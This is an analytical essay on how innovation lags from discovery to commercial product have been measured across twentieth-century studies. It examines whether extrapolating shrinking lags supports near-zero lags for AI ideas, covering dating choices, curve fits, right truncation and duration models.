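# Do Shrinking Innovation Lags Predict Near-Zero Lags for AI?

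## What an innovation lag is and why it matters for AI timelines

An innovation lag is the number of years from a discovery or invention to its first commercial introduction. Several studies of twentieth-century inventions found that these lags were getting shorter, in some cases steeply. If they kept falling, a new idea in artificial intelligence (AI) might now become a product almost at once. Whether it would affects forecasts of how soon AI could reshape the economy, and the answer depends a good deal on which dates people choose as the start and end of the lag.

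A long innovation lag gives forecasters advance notice of economic change. In 1964 the US Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to assess the pace of technological change and its effects over the next ten years. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission estimated that a major discovery might wait as long as 14 years for commercial use even on a small scale, and perhaps another five before its effect on the economy became large. It therefore forecast that most discoveries that would matter economically within the decade had already reached an identifiable stage of commercial development. Someone in 1966 who wanted to know what would change the economy by 1976 could look at what companies were already developing. With a lag near zero, that notice disappears, because a discovery nobody has made yet could be on sale next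 year.

### The stages between an idea and its wide use

The usual terms come from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who distinguished invention, innovation and diffusion in the 1930s. Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, illustrates the three with nuclear power. The invention was Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago, which showed that engineers could control a fission reaction. The innovation came sixteen years later, in 1958, when a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity. Diffusion took the next four decades, by the end of which more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of US electricity. "Innovation" in this literature therefore means the first commercial use, though in everyday speech it often means a new idea.

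To measure lags, researchers need somewhat finer divisions. Five events, in order, cover most of what they count:

1. Discovery: someone finds an effect or conceives an idea.
2. Demonstration of feasibility: an experiment or prototype shows that the idea works.
3. Start of commercial development: someone sees a market and commits money to making a product.
4. Launch: the product goes on sale, or a company first uses the process commercially.
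5. Wide use: much of the market has taken it up.

Frank Lynn, who studied 20 major innovations for the US commission, divided the innovation lag into two periods. The incubation period starts when someone has shown that a basic discovery is feasible and ends when commercial development begins. The commercial development period runs from the commitment of development money to the launch. Together, the two periods averaged 37 years in his earliest group of innovations and 14 in his latest. Because Lynn counts only from the point when feasibility is established, anyone who counts from the first idea will get a longer lag for the same invention.

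PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a study of how long solar power satellites might take to develop, describes incubation as a time when little concrete happens, because the idea still lacks things it needs before anyone can see its commercial potential. These missing things are called complements, and they can include a material, a power source or a distribution network. For Lynn's 20 cases, the survey gives averages of 19 years of incubation and 7 of commercial development, so most of the lag was waiting. Two examples from Klein's *From Invention to Commercialization*, a 1970s review by the licensing director of the chemical company Monsanto, show how much complements can matter. The heart pacemaker took 32 years from conception to first realisation. It met opposition inside and outside medicine, but the most serious obstacle was probably that the necessary electronics and materials did not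 exist. The videotape recorder, which needed only existing technology, took six years.

Researchers also disagree about where the lag ends. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, counts from the earliest conception of a product in substantially its commercial form to its first commercial application or sale. Klein uses the management scholar James Bright's eight-stage model of the process and ends the lag at the seventh stage, widespread adoption, rather than the sixth, commercial introduction. He dates the seventh stage to the year when income from the product first covers that year's expenses, so his definition includes some years after launch that Enos leaves out. Comparing an Enos lag from the 1930s with a Klein lag from the 1960s would show lags growing even if nothing had changed.

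### Xerography and its many lags

Xerography, the dry copying process used in office photocopiers, shows how much a measured innovation lag can depend on the dates chosen. Xerox's *The Story of Xerography* gives a date for nearly every step. The inventor, Chester Carlson, set out the principles in a patent application in October 1937. He and his assistant, Otto Kornei, made the first image on 22 October 1938. They charged a sulphur-coated plate by rubbing it with a handkerchief, covered it with a glass slide that had writing on it in ink, and put it under a bright lamp. They then dusted the plate with powder, which stuck where the ink had blocked the light.

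More than twenty companies turned Carlson down between 1939 and 1944. In 1944 Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, agreed to develop the process for a share of the royalties, and in 1947 Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later renamed itself Xerox, took a licence to build a machine. Haloid's first xerographic product came out in 1949. It was slow and dirty, and it found a market mainly because offices could use it to make masters for small printing presses. The Xerox 914, the push-button office copier Carlson had wanted all along, appeared in autumn 1959. The first customer's machine shipped in March 1960, and by the end of 1962 the company had shipped 10,000.

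From this one history, people have drawn or could draw all of the following lags:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934, Carlson begins work | About 1960, office copier | About 25 | Bright, in Klein |
| 1934, Carlson begins work | 1955–57, sales cover costs | 21–23 | Bright, in Klein |
| 1937, conception | 1959, office copier | 22 | Battelle, in Klein |
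| 1937, conception | 1950, first commercial use | 13 | Enos |
| 1938, first image | 1949, first product | 11 | Xerox |
| 1947, Haloid's licence | 1949, first product | 2 | Xerox |

None of these rows is a mistake. The biggest difference between them comes from which machine counts as the product. The University of Rochester's *Wilson and Carlson* gives ten years from Carlson's 1938 work to a working product and ten more to the 914 office copier, so counting to the 914 roughly doubles the lag.

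Lynn's two periods are no easier to apply. Carlson showed feasibility in 1938. If commercial development began with the Battelle contract, incubation lasted six years and development five. But Lynn's definition requires a reasonably well-defined commercial objective, and Battelle's staff were unsure what the process was for. Besides an office copier, they considered a toy for children and a machine for printing catalogues. 1947 therefore seems the better date for the start of development, which makes incubation nine years and development two. If the launch was the first shipment of the 914, development lasted thirteen years instead of two.

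The start date can matter even more than the end date. One of the oil-refining processes Enos studied, the Burton process, uses heat and pressure to break down, or "crack", heavy oil into petrol. Standard Oil of Indiana first ran it commercially in 1913. Enos links it to two inventions. Two English chemists patented cracking under pressure in 1889, and William Burton, a refinery manager, worked out around 1910 which part of the crude oil to use. The lag is 24 years from the first invention and 3 from the second. Enos calls the selection of a source invention "quite arbitrary". In his wider list of 35 products, the fluorescent lamp has a lag of 79 years because its start date is 1859. Leaving it out lowers the average lag from 13.6 years to 11.6.

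When measuring a trend in innovation lags, using the same definition throughout matters more than which definition a researcher picks. If researchers measured every lag from first sketch to first sale, the lags would all be long, but a fall in them would still be meaningful. Lags could appear to shrink just because researchers choose start dates differently for old and recent inventions. Historians have had a century to trace an old invention back to an obscure forerunner, while the natural start date for a recent one is the prototype everyone remembers.

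### Two lags that measure something else

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Each technology has a single innovation lag, though it may be hard to date, and a separate adoption lag for each country. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated adoption lags for 31 technologies across 139 countries. The average was 41 years, and newer technologies arrived sooner after invention. They fitted a curve to the growth of use in each country and inferred the arrival date from the curve's bend, rather than from records of first purchases. This works because use grows fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. The method can give odd results for individual countries. For example, the lowest estimates for 4G mobile networks put their arrival about four years before their invention.

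The invention dates in this work also mark different stages of development. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. They count 4G from 2009, when it went into commercial use in Norway. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and two years for 4G, but the solar figure includes the long development from laboratory to market. The 4G figure covers only the technology's spread from its first market to others, and leaves out the time engineers needed to turn the idea into a network.

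The innovation lag ends when a product launches, and the time competitors take to enter the market is a separate interval that starts then. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this second interval for 46 major products and found that it fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. This doesn't by itself show that innovation lags are shrinking, because rivals can learn to copy a product faster while inventors take as long as ever to produce the first one.

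Wide use takes more time. The economist Edwin Mansfield, whose figures the National Commission also used, found that after the first firm introduced an innovation, it took between 1 and 15 years for half the firms in the industry to follow. The commission dated a discovery's economic impact from its widespread acceptance, which comes after any innovation lag has ended.

### From inventions in general to AI

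Measuring a lag in AI requires the date of an idea and the date of a later result. Two natural candidate pairs are backpropagation and ImageNet, which came decades apart, and the transformer and ChatGPT, which came about five years apart.

Backpropagation is the standard method for training a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. It works back through the layers from the error in the network's output, computing how changing each weight would alter that error. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that became the basis of a yearly object-recognition contest for programs. In 2012 a neural network won the contest by a wide margin, and much of the field then turned to neural networks.

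*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for translating text. The transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh each word in a passage against the others. During training it processes the words in parallel, which is much faster. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a transformer.

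Transformative AI would go well beyond these. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. The definition is based on the size of AI's effect on the world, and Karnofsky meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which describe what a system can do. A chatbot with a billion users would count only if its effects were on the scale of either revolution.

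An AI timeline, in this context, is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Any such forecast has to allow some years for turning ideas into systems that people use, and the argument from shrinking lags concerns those years. It has three steps:

1. Through the twentieth century, the time from a discovery to its first commercial product fell.
2. The fall has continued and applies to AI, so the lag for a new AI idea is now close to zero.
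3. Transformative AI is therefore near, because AI ideas will become products almost as soon as researchers have them.

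## What the twentieth-century measurements show

A few famous cases can make innovation lags appear to be shrinking. The economist Wassily Leontief used four to argue that they were. The steam engine took nearly a hundred years to establish itself in industry, electric power less than fifty and the internal combustion engine only thirty, while the vacuum tube was in almost every American home within fifteen years. These are times to wide use, and the time from invention to first commercial use can look quite different. In Enos's list of 35 products, that took 11 years for James Watt's steam engine. It averages 6.4 years for the five eighteenth-century machines on the list (two steam engines and three for spinning) and 14.8 years for the thirty later products.

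Finding a trend takes more cases, all dated by the same rule. Researchers compiled several such sets between the 1960s and the 1990s. Frank Lynn's shows a steep fall in the innovation lag, while the others show little or no change.

### Lynn's 20 innovations

Lynn chose 20 major innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950. For each he measured the incubation period and the commercial development period. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed his averages, in years:

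| Group | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early twentieth century (1885–1919) | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| After the First World War (1920–44) | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| After the Second World War (1945–64) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer market | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial market | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Private funding | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federal funding | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The total lag fell by 23 years, or about 60%, from the first period to the last. Incubation accounts for 21 of those years, which matters for whether the lag can keep falling towards zero.

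The lower half of the table shows that consumer products reached the market 14 years sooner than industrial ones, and that federally funded innovations took 12 years less than privately funded ones. Both gaps are larger than the ten-year drop between the interwar and post-war groups. If the later groups contained more consumer products or more federal projects, part of the fall reflects a change in the kinds of innovation Lynn counted. Federal spending on research grew greatly during the Second World War, so federal projects were probably not spread evenly over the three periods. The commission did not break down the lags by both period and market, or by both period and funder, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since even a switch from all industrial to all consumer products would account for only 14 of the 23 years.

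The groups are also small. Lynn's overall averages (19 and 7 years) are consistent with three groups of six or seven innovations each. In a group that size, one innovation that waited 60 years longer than the rest would raise the average by about nine years. Enos's list includes similarly long waits, 56 years for the gyro-compass and 53 for the cotton picker. PRC, which reprinted Lynn's individual cases in its survey, noted that they varied widely, particularly in incubation.

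The commission wrote that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive", although it thought there was certainly evidence of faster development, and it declined to endorse the findings of any study it had commissioned. It also noted that output per hour of work in the US private economy grew at about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and at 3.2% from 1947 to 1965. The commission considered this consistent with Lynn's shrinking lags, but the support is weak. Without agriculture, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%, and the commission itself noted that output per hour also depends on education, health and equipment.

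### Mansfield's 12 innovations

Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries for the same commission, including the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler. The commission called his evidence that innovations were spreading faster than before "slight and unclear". He measured how fast other firms copied the first user, so his evidence neither supports nor contradicts a fall in the innovation lag.

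Mansfield estimated the lag from invention to innovation at about 14 years on average. The commission described his figures as not very different from Lynn's, which is true of Lynn's post-war group. But Mansfield's cases go back to the 1890s, and nearly all of them are equipment or processes for industry, so the natural comparison is with Lynn's industrial innovations, which averaged 34 years. The two averages differ by 20 years even though both cover major industrial innovations from roughly the same decades. This is probably because Lynn measured from a basic discovery and Mansfield from a more finished invention.

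### Battelle's nine cases and Klein's review

Battelle, the research organisation that had developed xerography, later traced nine innovations from first conception to first realisation. Klein gives the dates:

| Innovation | Conception | Realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
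| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Videotape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Xerography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |

The nine innovations had an average lag of 18 years. The three that reached realisation in 1960 or later averaged 19, and Battelle concluded that it had no evidence that lags were shortening. Without the pacemaker, however, the other two recent innovations averaged only 12.5 years.

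Sorting the same cases by the year of conception gives the opposite result. The six ideas from before 1950 took 22 years on average, and the three from 1950 and 1951 took 10. Some decline would appear even if innovation had not sped up, because Battelle's results came out in 1973 and could not include an idea from 1950 that needed 30 years. Statisticians call this right truncation. Sorting by completion date avoids it but can produce the reverse error. If a list starts with inventions of 1902, anything on it that reached the market by 1910 must have done so within eight years.

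Klein's other large set of cases shows both effects. The economist John Jewkes and his co-authors had compiled histories of major inventions, and Alfred Brown had used them to compare dates of invention and innovation. Klein combined their material into a table of 20 chemical innovations, from Bakelite to Teflon. The lags range from 3 to 39 years, with an average of 10 and a median of 8. (Klein writes that fewer than half took less than ten years, but in his table 11 of the 20 did.) Lags seem to grow when the cases are sorted by date of commercial success, with the first ten averaging 8.2 years and the last ten 12.0, but seem to shrink when they are sorted by date of invention, with averages of 12.3 and 7.9. Much of the difference in each case comes from silicones, which took from 1904 to 1943. Without them, both differences are under two years.

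Klein also reports that more than half of 27 electrical and mechanical innovations took more than ten years, and that seven projects at his own company, Monsanto, took between 6 and 22 years, with an average of 12. Pesticides that US regulators registered in 1974–75 took an average of 97 months from discovery to registration. Getting from the first experimental petition to full registration took 42 of those months, and better engineering would do little to shorten that delay.

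From all this Klein concluded in 1977 that innovation still took 10 to 25 years and that little had changed or was likely to. Klein, Monsanto's licensing director, was arguing against shorter patents. Long lags suited that argument, since a company that needs 15 years to reach a profit gets little from a patent that expires in ten. Most of his figures come from other people, so his job gives little reason to distrust them. The bigger problem is that most of them show that lags were long, not that they had stayed the same. An average of 12 years at Monsanto would be consistent with a fall from 30. Only the Battelle comparison bears directly on change, and it has three recent cases.

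Enos's work on oil refining is a cleaner test because one person dated a series of similar processes in one industry. Four processes that cracked oil with heat went into operation between 1920 and 1922, on average 10.5 years after the first invention he links to each. Four later processes that used catalysts began operating between 1936 and 1950, after an average of 10.75 years. These figures exclude the Burton process, whose lag could be 3 years or 24. Eight cases can't settle much either, but the lag in oil cracking hardly changed over three decades in which Lynn's averages dropped sharply.

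### Household products from 1908 to 1983

The largest and most recent of these samples comes from *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999), which covers 32 consumer durables in the United States, from the vacuum cleaner to the mobile phone. Their "incubation time", which differs from Lynn's incubation period, starts with the last patent anyone filed on the product before its launch, which they take as the point when the invention was essentially complete. It ends when substantial sales begin, often some time after the first attempts to sell the product.

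This interval averaged 8.3 years, with a median of 7. The electric carving knife took less than a year and the dishwasher took 23 years. The correlation between the length of the interval and the year of launch was 0.02, where −1 would mean a perfectly steady fall and 0 no linear trend. The averages were also similar on either side of 1945, at 8.5 years for the 17 earlier products and 8.0 for the 15 later ones. Some of the longest intervals are recent, including 17 years for the video recorder, 14 for the CD player and 13 each for the personal computer and the mobile phone.

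Kohli and colleagues had predicted no change, and they mention two limits of their data. They included only products that eventually sold well, and both of their dates are rough, since products keep evolving after any given patent and early sales records are patchy. Random errors in dates push a correlation towards zero, so they could hide a real trend. With 32 products, a measured correlation of 0.02 is also compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.33 and 0.37. At the bottom of that range, the interval would have been shrinking by about 0.8 years per decade. Lynn's total fell by four or five years per decade, and a decline that large in the interval Kohli and colleagues measured would be hard to miss.

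The year used for sorting matters in this sample too. Correlating the 32 intervals with the year of invention instead of the year of launch gives about −0.22, and right truncation would also produce a negative correlation.

Kohli and colleagues did find that one interval, the time from launch to peak sales, was getting shorter (its correlation with launch year was −0.61), but this interval begins after the innovation lag ends. The data also leave out the video recorder, the CD player, the personal computer and the mobile phone, whose sales had not yet peaked. Including them might have weakened the trend.

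### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different stretches of time.

| Study | Cases | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average, years | Change in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn | 20 major innovations | Feasible discovery | Launch | 26 | Fell from 37 to 14 |
| Mansfield | 12 industrial innovations | Invention | First commercial use | 14 | No trend reported |
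| Battelle, in Klein | 9 varied innovations | Conception | First realisation | 18 | No shortening |
| Jewkes and Brown, in Klein | 20 chemical innovations | Invention | Commercial success | 10 | Depends on sorting |
| Enos | 8 oil-cracking processes | Invention | First commercial operation | 11 | Flat |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 household products | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | 8 | Flat |

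Almost all of the decline Lynn found is in the time between a feasible discovery and the decision to spend money on a product. Kohli and colleagues start counting once the invention is essentially complete, when most of that time has already passed. Both findings could be right, because companies may have become much quicker to see uses for a discovery while the step from a finished invention to real sales took as long as ever.

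The two kinds of measurement can give very different lags for the same invention. Enos and Kohli et al. both say the fluorescent lamp went on sale in 1938, but Enos starts from 1859 and gets a lag of 79 years, while Kohli et al. start from 1934 and get four. Even researchers using the same histories can disagree. Enos and Klein both took crease-resistant fabrics from Jewkes and end the lag in 1932, but Enos starts in 1918 and gets 14 years, while Klein starts in 1929 and gets three.

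The choice of products also affects the measured trend. The electric knife, the trash compactor and the vacuum cleaner needed no complements and reached substantial sales within about a year. The dishwasher needed special soap, and households had to change how they divided the washing-up. A sample that shifts over time from one type of product to the other will show a trend even if each type takes as long as it always did.

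Agarwal and Gort measured how soon competitors entered after a launch, so the fall they found, from almost 33 years to 3.4, does not support Lynn's finding. Lynn's study is therefore the only one of these to find a large fall in the innovation lag. Right truncation does not obviously explain that fall, because he seems to have grouped his cases by when commercial development began, and by then every incubation period, long or short, had ended. A bias in the starting dates is harder to rule out, because historians can place a "basic discovery" further back for older inventions. The wait before commercial development probably shortened in the first half of the century, but Lynn's figures do not reliably show by how much. His totals give only three points for fitting a curve, each an average of perhaps six or seven innovations.

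## Fitting a curve to the lags and extending it

To extend a trend, a forecaster picks a formula, fits it to the measured lags and calculates its value for a later year. With Lynn's figures, whether the predicted innovation lag ever reaches zero depends only on which formula the forecaster picks.

### Two curves through Lynn's averages

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed one average lag for each of three periods, so each average has to be assigned to a year. The midpoint of each period is the natural choice, but it is an assumption, because Lynn's cases may have bunched at one end of a period. Using midpoints gives a lag of 37 years in 1902 (for 1885–1919), 24 years in 1932 (for 1920–44) and 14 years in 1954.5 (for 1945–64).

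The usual way to fit a straight line is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points as small as possible:

1. The average year is 1929.5 and the average lag is 25 years.
2. The three years lie −27.5, 2.5 and 25 away from the average year. The three lags lie 12, −1 and −11 away from the average lag.
3. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives −330 − 2.5 − 275 = −607.5. Squaring the year distances and adding gives 1,387.5.
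4. The slope is −607.5 ÷ 1,387.5, or −0.438.

The lag therefore falls by about 0.44 years per year. At that rate, it drops from 25 years in 1929.5 to zero 57 years later, in about 1987.

On an exponential curve, the lag falls by the same percentage each year instead of the same number of years. Fitting one means putting a straight line through the natural logarithms of the lags (3.611, 3.178 and 2.639) in the same way. The slope is −0.0183, a fall of about 1.8% a year. The halving time is ln 2 (0.693) divided by 0.0183, or about 38 years. The curve never reaches zero, because half of a positive number is still positive.

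| Year | Lynn's average | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 37 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 1932 | 24 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| 1954.5 | 14 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| 1970 | – | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| 1987 | – | −0.2 | 8.1 |
| 2017 | – | −13.3 | 4.7 |

At the three midpoints, the lags predicted by the curves differ by less than two years. By 2017, the year of the transformer paper, they differ by 18 years, and the straight line predicts a lag of minus 13 years, meaning that products would go on sale before the discovery they are based on.

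The straight line passes within 0.1 years of all three averages, while the exponential misses the middle one by 1.9 years. This is only very weak evidence for the line, because each average probably covers only six or seven innovations. Battelle's nine lags have a standard deviation of about 8 years. If Lynn's cases vary as much, each of his averages has a standard error of about 3 years, so chance could easily produce a miss of 1.9 years, and the line's near-perfect fit is mostly luck. With that much variation, the 95% range for the date when the line reaches zero runs from about 1970 to the early 2020s.

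The results also depend on the midpoints. Commercial development of Lynn's latest innovations began no later than 1950, so his last group may belong nearer 1947.5 than 1954.5. Moving it there makes the zero date earlier, about 1978. The exponential's halving time drops to 34 years, and its predicted lag for 2017 drops to 3.7 years.

A bigger problem for the straight line is that Lynn's two periods shrank at very different rates. A line through the incubation averages (30, 16 and 9 years) reaches zero around 1975, while a line through the commercial development averages (7, 8 and 5) reaches it in about 2124. The total reaches zero in 1987 only because the incubation line has fallen to −4.7 years by then, cancelling 4.7 years of development. A negative incubation period is impossible because it would mean starting development before the discovery. Fitting a separate exponential to each period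 avoids this and gives 2.2 years of incubation and 3.9 of development in 2017, a total of 6.1 years instead of 4.7.

Lags did not vanish everywhere around 1987. Genetically modified crops still take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. But one slow kind of product is weak evidence about the average lag, and it can't show that the exponential is right. The three averages are also compatible with other curves, including one that levels off above zero.

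### Adoption lags in 139 countries

Fink and colleagues fitted an exponential to far more data. They measured adoption lags, so their study cannot replace Lynn's, but it shows how much an extrapolation can vary even with over a thousand observations.

They began with 2,233 pairs of a technology and a country. They kept 1,275 of these, and dropped estimates that were too imprecise or put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. They then related the natural logarithm of the lag to the year of invention, giving each technology equal weight:

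log lag = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 1820, the formula gives a lag of 77 years. The lag then falls by about 1.1% a year, halving about every 62 years. For 2017, the logarithm of the lag is 4.350 − 0.0111 × 197 = 2.163, which corresponds to 8.7 years. The R² is 0.47, so the year of invention accounts for 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag.

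Fink and colleagues built on an earlier model with 25 technologies, which Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, had used to compare rich and poor countries. The two worldwide curves are almost the same, but the results for different subsets of the newer data are far apart:

| Curve | Halving time, years | Lag for 2017, years | Lag falls to one year in about |
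|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Mestieri, all countries | 65 | 8.5 | 2219 |
| Fink and colleagues, all countries | 62 | 8.7 | 2212 |
| Advanced economies only | 102 | 10.4 | 2362 |
| Developing economies only | 57 | 8.5 | 2192 |
| Technologies from before 1990 | 75 | 11.4 | 2281 |
| Technologies from after 1990 | 12 | 2.1 | 2030 |

The post-1990 curve is the only one that suggests adoption lags will be negligible any time soon, and it rests on just three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. These are successive versions of one technology, and each could use some of the masts, operators and customers of the one before. Fink and colleagues date all three from their commercial launch, which leaves out their development. Only 23 of the 110 country estimates for 2G passed the quality checks. For advanced economies, the post-1990 curve uses only 12 observations, and Fink and colleagues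 advise caution about it. Its halving time of 12 years describes how quickly countries upgraded their phone networks, and there is little reason to apply it to anything else.

The curves for advanced and developing economies cross around 1980. Taken literally, they mean that anything invented since then reaches developing countries first, but Fink and colleagues find that advanced economies consistently adopt earlier. The year of invention is also a poor guide to the lag for any single technology. Their data set dates mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all to 1973, for which the worldwide curve gives a lag of 14 years. The actual average was 14 years for mobile phones and personal computers, but 37 for electric cars.

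A rough calculation from the published slope and R² suggests that about 95% of individual lags fall within a factor of four of the worldwide curve, in either direction. For a technology invented in 2017, that range is about 2 to 37 years before it reaches a given country.

None of these curves ever reaches zero, because they use the logarithm of the lag, and a logarithm exists only for positive numbers. The formula would give a positive lag even if every new technology arrived everywhere at once. The worldwide curve also leaves out 38 of the 1,275 pairs, presumably because their estimated lags were zero or negative. Eight of the 38 are among the 98 pairs for mobile networks. Leaving out the shortest lags makes recent lags look a little longer than they were.

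The regressions measure adoption lags, not innovation lags, but WIPO's accounts of these results can give the impression that the innovation lag itself has collapsed. In the report's opening chapter, Fink and colleagues describe the trend as a drastic shortening of the time between invention and first use, and WIPO (2026) announced it under the heading "From adoption lags to real-time diffusion".

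### Sorting by start year or end year

As with Battelle's and Klein's cases, the year used for sorting can completely change an extrapolation. Kohli and colleagues give both the start and end year for each of their 32 household products, which is enough to calculate the size of the effect. Their interval isn't quite the innovation lag, but the arithmetic is the same for any lag.

A straight line fitted to the 32 intervals, plotted against year of invention, falls by 0.054 years per year. It gives a lag of 4.0 years for a product invented in 2017 and reaches zero in about 2091. When the same intervals are plotted against year of launch, the line rises by 0.004 years per year, so it gives a lag of 8.6 years for a product launched in 2017 and never reaches zero.

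The difference is a matter of arithmetic. The launch year is the invention year plus the lag, so products with long lags move further to the right when a researcher sorts by launch. The effect has an exact size. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and variance measures how much a single quantity varies:

covariance of lag and launch year = covariance of lag and invention year + variance of lag

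For Kohli's products, the covariance between lag and end year is 2, which is the covariance between lag and start year (−31) plus the variance of the lags (33). Variance is positive whenever lags differ, so sorting by end year instead of start year raises the covariance. When lags vary a lot, as they do here, that can turn a falling trend into a flat or rising one.

Both ways of sorting are valid, but they answer different questions. The launch-year line shows how long before launch a given year's products were invented, while the invention-year line shows how long a given year's ideas took to become products, which is what someone with a new idea wants to know. Epidemiologists face the same choice when they measure the time from infection to illness. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024)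 recommends following people forward from the start date where possible.

One reason for this advice is that sorting by end date makes lags look shorter when the number of starts is growing. In a growing epidemic, most infections are recent, so short delays since infection are over-represented among today's new patients. The same would happen with inventions. Suppose lags average 20 years, follow an exponential distribution (in which short lags are the most common) and never change. The products launched in any year will have an average lag of 20 years if the number of new ideas per year is constant, but only 12.5 years if that number has long been growing by 3% a year.

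This could affect Lynn's result, because he seems to have grouped his cases by when incubation ended. If discoveries became more frequent during the century, more of the cases in his later groups would come from recent discoveries, and average incubation would fall even if companies developed them no faster. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 30 years to 9, because under the same assumptions, growth in discoveries would have had to rise from zero to nearly 8% a year.

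The invention-year line also has a problem, because one product, the dishwasher, accounts for most of its slope. The dishwasher is the earliest invention in the table (1889) and has the longest interval. Without it, the slope flattens from −0.054 to −0.016 and the zero date moves from about 2091 to about 2420.

### Lags that have not ended yet

Sorting by start year also brings back the problem of right truncation, which can be severe. In the same imaginary world, where lags always average 20 years, the 40-year-old ideas that have become products took 13.7 years on average. The 10-year-old ideas that have become products took only 4.6 years on average, because none of them could have taken more than 10. A researcher who sorted these products by start year would find a steep decline in lags, even though the true average had stayed the same.

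The same illusion appears in other fields. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) looks at records of people in France and in England and Wales who lived to extreme ages. The highest age at death falls for later birth years because the people in those generations who will live longest are still alive. In epidemics, the bias can affect policy. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate that the early strain of COVID-19 took an average of 3.49 days to cause symptoms, or 4.69 days after correcting for right truncation. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14.

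A simple way to reduce the problem is to compare only ideas that have had the same amount of time to succeed. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026), a study of how often later patents build on new technologies, has a full 20 years of data for only 34.2% of its technologies. It therefore includes a second analysis of only the first ten years, using 179,459 technologies with data for that whole period.

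The same approach works for Kohli's table. Its latest launch was in 1983, so if the record effectively ends there, a product invented in 1970 could appear only if it took 13 years or less to launch. But 23 of the 32 products were invented in 1960 or earlier, so each had at least 23 years to launch, and no interval in the table is longer than that. Among these 23, the slope is −0.058, almost the same as for all 32, so right truncation doesn't seem to produce the decline in this sample. The dishwasher is a better explanation, since without it the slope for the older products is slightly positive.

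A fixed window hides any lag longer than the window. WIPO (2026) measured how long a patent waits before a patent from another country first cites it. The average fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to just under 2 years in 2020. That is a fall of about 30%, though WIPO describes it as a halving. The average counts only citations within five years and leaves out patents without any, so a patent that waited six years for its first foreign citation has no effect on it. WIPO also left out the most recent years because of truncation.

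The patent figures also show that a trend can reverse. Drugs and biotechnology started out 5% faster than the average for all fields and were 10% faster by the early 2000s. They then slowed, and at one point were 25% slower than average. A curve fitted to their relative speed in 2000, using the data up to then, would have predicted that their lead would keep growing.

### Duration models

A duration model suits this kind of data better than a curve through averages, because it describes the whole spread of lags, not just the typical lag, and how that spread shifts with the start year. It can also use recent ideas without treating the quick ones as typical.

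The model starts from a probability distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that an idea from a given year reaches the market within t years, and let f(t) be the corresponding density, which measures how likely a lag of about t years is. A common choice is to let the logarithm of the lag follow a bell curve whose centre moves with the start year:

log lag = a + b × start year + random variation

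The researcher looks for the values of a, b and the amount of variation that make the observed lags most probable. If b is negative, lags are falling, and the halving time is 0.693 divided by the size of b.

This step includes the correction for right truncation. Suppose the data end in year C and contain only finished products. An idea from year s can then appear only if its lag is at most C − s years. It therefore contributes f(lag) ÷ F(C − s) to the calculation, which is the density of its lag among the lags short enough to appear. For an old idea, F(C − s) is close to 1 and the division changes little. In the imaginary world with a 20-year average, F is only 0.39 for a 10-year-old idea, because 61% of such ideas have not yet become products.

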